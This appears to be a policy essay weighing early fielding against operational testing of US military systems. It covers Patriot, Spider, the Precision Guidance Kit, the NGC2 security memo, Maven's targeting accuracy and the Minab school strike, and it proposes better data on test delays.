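Discovering a system's flaws late can mean losing the whole investment. In 2011, Gilmore, the test office's director, cited an Army study that found the Army had ended 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010. Since 1996, it had spent more than $1 billion a year on programs it later canceled, excluding the largest of them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives a newer example, the Army's augmented-reality headset. The Army cancels programs for many reasons, including changes in strategy, so earlier tests would have saved only some of this money.

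### Three Army systems that troops received early

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update of the earlier study, includes three cases in which soldiers got a system before it had passed its tests. The results were quite different, which averages don't show.

The first, a version of the Patriot air defense system, missed some of its key requirements in a 2002 operational test. The Army put off the decision on full production but kept buying missiles, and took Patriot to Iraq in 2003. It did well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the test, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. DOT&E doesn't connect those deaths to the requirements Patriot had missed, so the deaths don't prove that a longer test would have saved anyone.

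Spider is a kind of minefield made of networked munitions that soldiers control from a distance. Engineers had checked that it met its technical requirements, but in operational tests ordinary soldiers couldn't work its complicated software. The Army still sent 66 systems to units in 2009 as an urgent measure, and heard that units made only limited use of them. Spider passed testing in November 2012, after the Army improved the software and training. Full production came seven years late, but the troops who got Spider early seem to have gained very little.

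The Precision Guidance Kit, which turns an ordinary artillery shell into a guided one, is a better case for fielding a system early, because the Army fixed the known fault first. In tests in 2009 and 2010, the kit worked 63 percent of the time, short of the planned 87 percent. Engineers redesigned it, and it did well in new reliability tests. The Army then sent about 1,300 kits to deployed forces in 2013, two years before the kit passed its full operational test. Even so, reliability problems returned when production moved to another factory. An AI developer that retrains a model takes a similar risk, because the good results came from testing the earlier version.

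Tests can also find faults that users wouldn't recognize. The test office's 2014 report describes a Navy helicopter sensor for aiming missiles at small, fast boats. Its average score met the requirements, but when statisticians separated the results by conditions, they found it was failing badly in some of them. Similarly, the vehicle model's overall figure doesn't show its poor results in rain.

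### The NGC2 memo

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a defense technology company, a $100 million contract to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and headquarters, and runs AI applications on their combined data. On September 5 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". He considered an adversary too likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing, according to a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

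Chiulli listed basic flaws. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance. The system kept no log of what users did, and it ran third-party applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One contained 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed to be examined.

The trials went ahead, and later in September soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado fired 26 live howitzer missions using the new system, next to crews using the old one. Anduril said the crews using the old system struggled with delays while the others fired "in seconds".

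When the memo leaked in October, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing security problems. The Army and Anduril both said they had already dealt with the flaws, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). If they had, the repairs took about a month. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on features that its software already had but that weren't in the first prototype.

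On July 29, 2026, after a large exercise in the California desert, the Army announced that it would expand NGC2, beginning with the headquarters of I Corps later that year. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division had tried the system, called it "functional but not optimized". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough". The announcement (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026) includes no figures for errors, security or time saved.

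Supporters of speed can fairly cite this case. The Army gave soldiers a prototype within weeks, found the flaws while the system was still a prototype, and fixed them between trials. An older program might have spent years writing requirements for access controls before any soldier used the system.

Defenders of testing can also cite this case, because Anduril had left out basic features such as access controls and logs, and might have left them out for longer if Chiulli hadn't examined the prototype. Without logs, nobody could later show whether a user had misused classified data in the meantime. The review also doesn't seem to have delayed anything, so it is a poor example of testing causing delay.

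Outsiders can't verify the repairs, since the public evidence consists mainly of assurances from the Army and the contractors. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should have brought the right people into a conversation. Talking is often quicker, and Chiulli could have done both. But if nobody had written down the flaws, an official deciding on the next expansion would have a hard time checking whether a team had fixed them.

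### Drone boats, Maven and the late demonstrations

Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy trial off California, one drone boat stopped because of a software fault and another ran into it and over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain survived. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. Finding such faults is one purpose of a trial, and the Navy found these before it depended on the boats in a war. But trials can also endanger the people nearby, and the captain could have drowned.

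Maven scored 60 percent in its last published accuracy tests, from 2024, against 84 percent for human analysts. The Army could still have been right to deploy it, depending on the task. Suppose that in an hour analysts can examine 100 objects and get 84 right, while Maven examines 1,000 and gets 600 right. A commander looking for signs of an enemy advance may prefer Maven's 600 correct identifications, but one choosing what to bomb has to worry about its 400 errors and whether anyone has time to catch them.

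That second use has grown enormously. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude running inside it, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Those 1,000 targets can't be assumed to have a 40 percent error rate, because recognizing an object is only one step in choosing a target, people reviewed the results, and the software had two more years of development. The useful comparison would be between analysts with and without Maven at the speed of a real campaign, but the Pentagon hasn't published one.

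There is also little public evidence so far that loosening the rules has produced working systems sooner. The January 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon's flagship AI projects until July for their first demonstrations. War on the Rocks says the department missed that deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. It doesn't know why, and the reason may have nothing to do with tests. A project that skipped every test could still be delayed by security clearances, which take most of a year for a new engineer, and by the accreditation of the Pentagon's own computing sites, which takes six to 18 months.

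In October GAO published a survey of officials responsible for ten AI uses, out of more than 300 in development, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include testing and monitoring. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to apply those principles, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026), and some projects were still at an early stage.

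These answers are easy to misread, because a team that reports a risk may have tested more carefully than a team that reports none, and ten selected projects can't establish a rate for the other 290 or so. GAO's findings about staff are firmer. The office that helps projects apply the principles had filled three of its ten positions by February, and the department hadn't finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working group meant to spread good practice didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems in that period that closer collaboration might have eased. A shortage of people who can help with tests slows testing, which makes testing itself look like the obstacle.

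### The Minab school strike

At worst, a bad targeting process leads to an attack on the wrong people. During the Iran war, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26.

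Outlook India (2026) reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* that Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

Which of these explanations is right affects what kind of test could have caught the fault. If the military's records still listed the school as a military building, software could have recognized the building correctly and still proposed it as a target. A test of image recognition wouldn't have found that fault. Testers would have had to examine the whole process, including how old the data were and whether the officers approving targets had time to question them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*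 that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Until the Pentagon publishes what happened, nobody can say whether the strike resulted from skipping a test, from a mistake that had little to do with AI, or from both.

### With and without a way back

Distinguishing reversible field tests from irreversible deployments resolves much of the disagreement. In the vehicle example, relying on the model gains about 65 vehicles a month if analysts find 800 of every 1,000 by eye, and loses about 35 if they find 900. Suppose the commander thinks the two detection rates are equally likely and expects to use this version for a year. The table shows the average result of four plans.

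| Plan | Average extra vehicles found in the year |
|---|---|
| Deploy now and never compare the model with analysts | 180 |
| Test for six months, then deploy only if it is better | 195 |
| Test for one month, then deploy only if it is better | about 358 |
| Deploy now, compare for one month, and withdraw it if it is worse | about 373 |

A short test is much better than no test, but a long one loses most of the advantage. In this example, a test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 54 percent of the time the version will be in use. That limit is six and a half months for a version that lasts a year, or 16 days if the Pentagon replaces its models every 30 days.

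Deploying at once, as supporters of speed recommend, is the best of the four plans. But it works only because somebody makes the comparison and the commander acts on it. It also works only if a bad month can be made up later. If the worse model also did permanent harm in that month, equal to missing 30 more vehicles, the one-month test would be just as good. Troops firing on a friendly truck would be much worse than that.

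So besides the legal right to switch the model off, the commander needs analysts who stay in practice by searching some images by eye, and old equipment that still works. The old equipment was still working in the September trials of NGC2, where crews using it fired alongside. But the Army intends NGC2 to replace its older systems, so going back will become harder as more units change over, without anyone deciding that it should.

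Some uses can cause irreversible harm on the first day, such as a missile hitting a building or an intruder copying classified data. A shadow test is still possible in these cases, either in an exercise or alongside a real operation. The argument for testing first is strongest here, because the usual reply is that troops will find the faults in use, and by then the harm may already be done.

### Data that could settle the dispute

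Both sides rely on figures collected for another purpose. Better figures would be inexpensive to collect. For each system, an office could record when the project was waiting for testers, running a test, and repairing what the test found. The test office counted waiting and testing together, only when something went wrong, and left out the time the schedule allowed for them. With the dates, an auditor could see whether a project had waited five months for a two-week test, which is an argument for more testers, or had spent five months on repairs.

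The records would need to include projects that finished on time, and what each repair cost at the stage where somebody found the fault. They should also cover each system for at least a year after deployment. If systems with shortened tests arrived six months earlier and had no more serious faults, the supporters of speed would be right about that kind of system. If they arrived earlier but units left them unused, as they did Spider, the time saved would be worth little.

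GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract, because their policies didn't require it. All four agreed to change this.

The Army could gather stronger evidence as it expands NGC2. It can't equip every unit at once, so some will have to wait anyway. Among units that are equally ready, it could draw lots to decide which get each new version immediately and which get it after a month of independent tests. It could then compare how quickly and accurately the two groups work in the same exercises, and how many security faults turn up in each. For Maven, the Pentagon could repeat the 2024 evaluation with the current version and add a third group,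 analysts using the software under time pressure. It could publish the three percentages without revealing how the software works.
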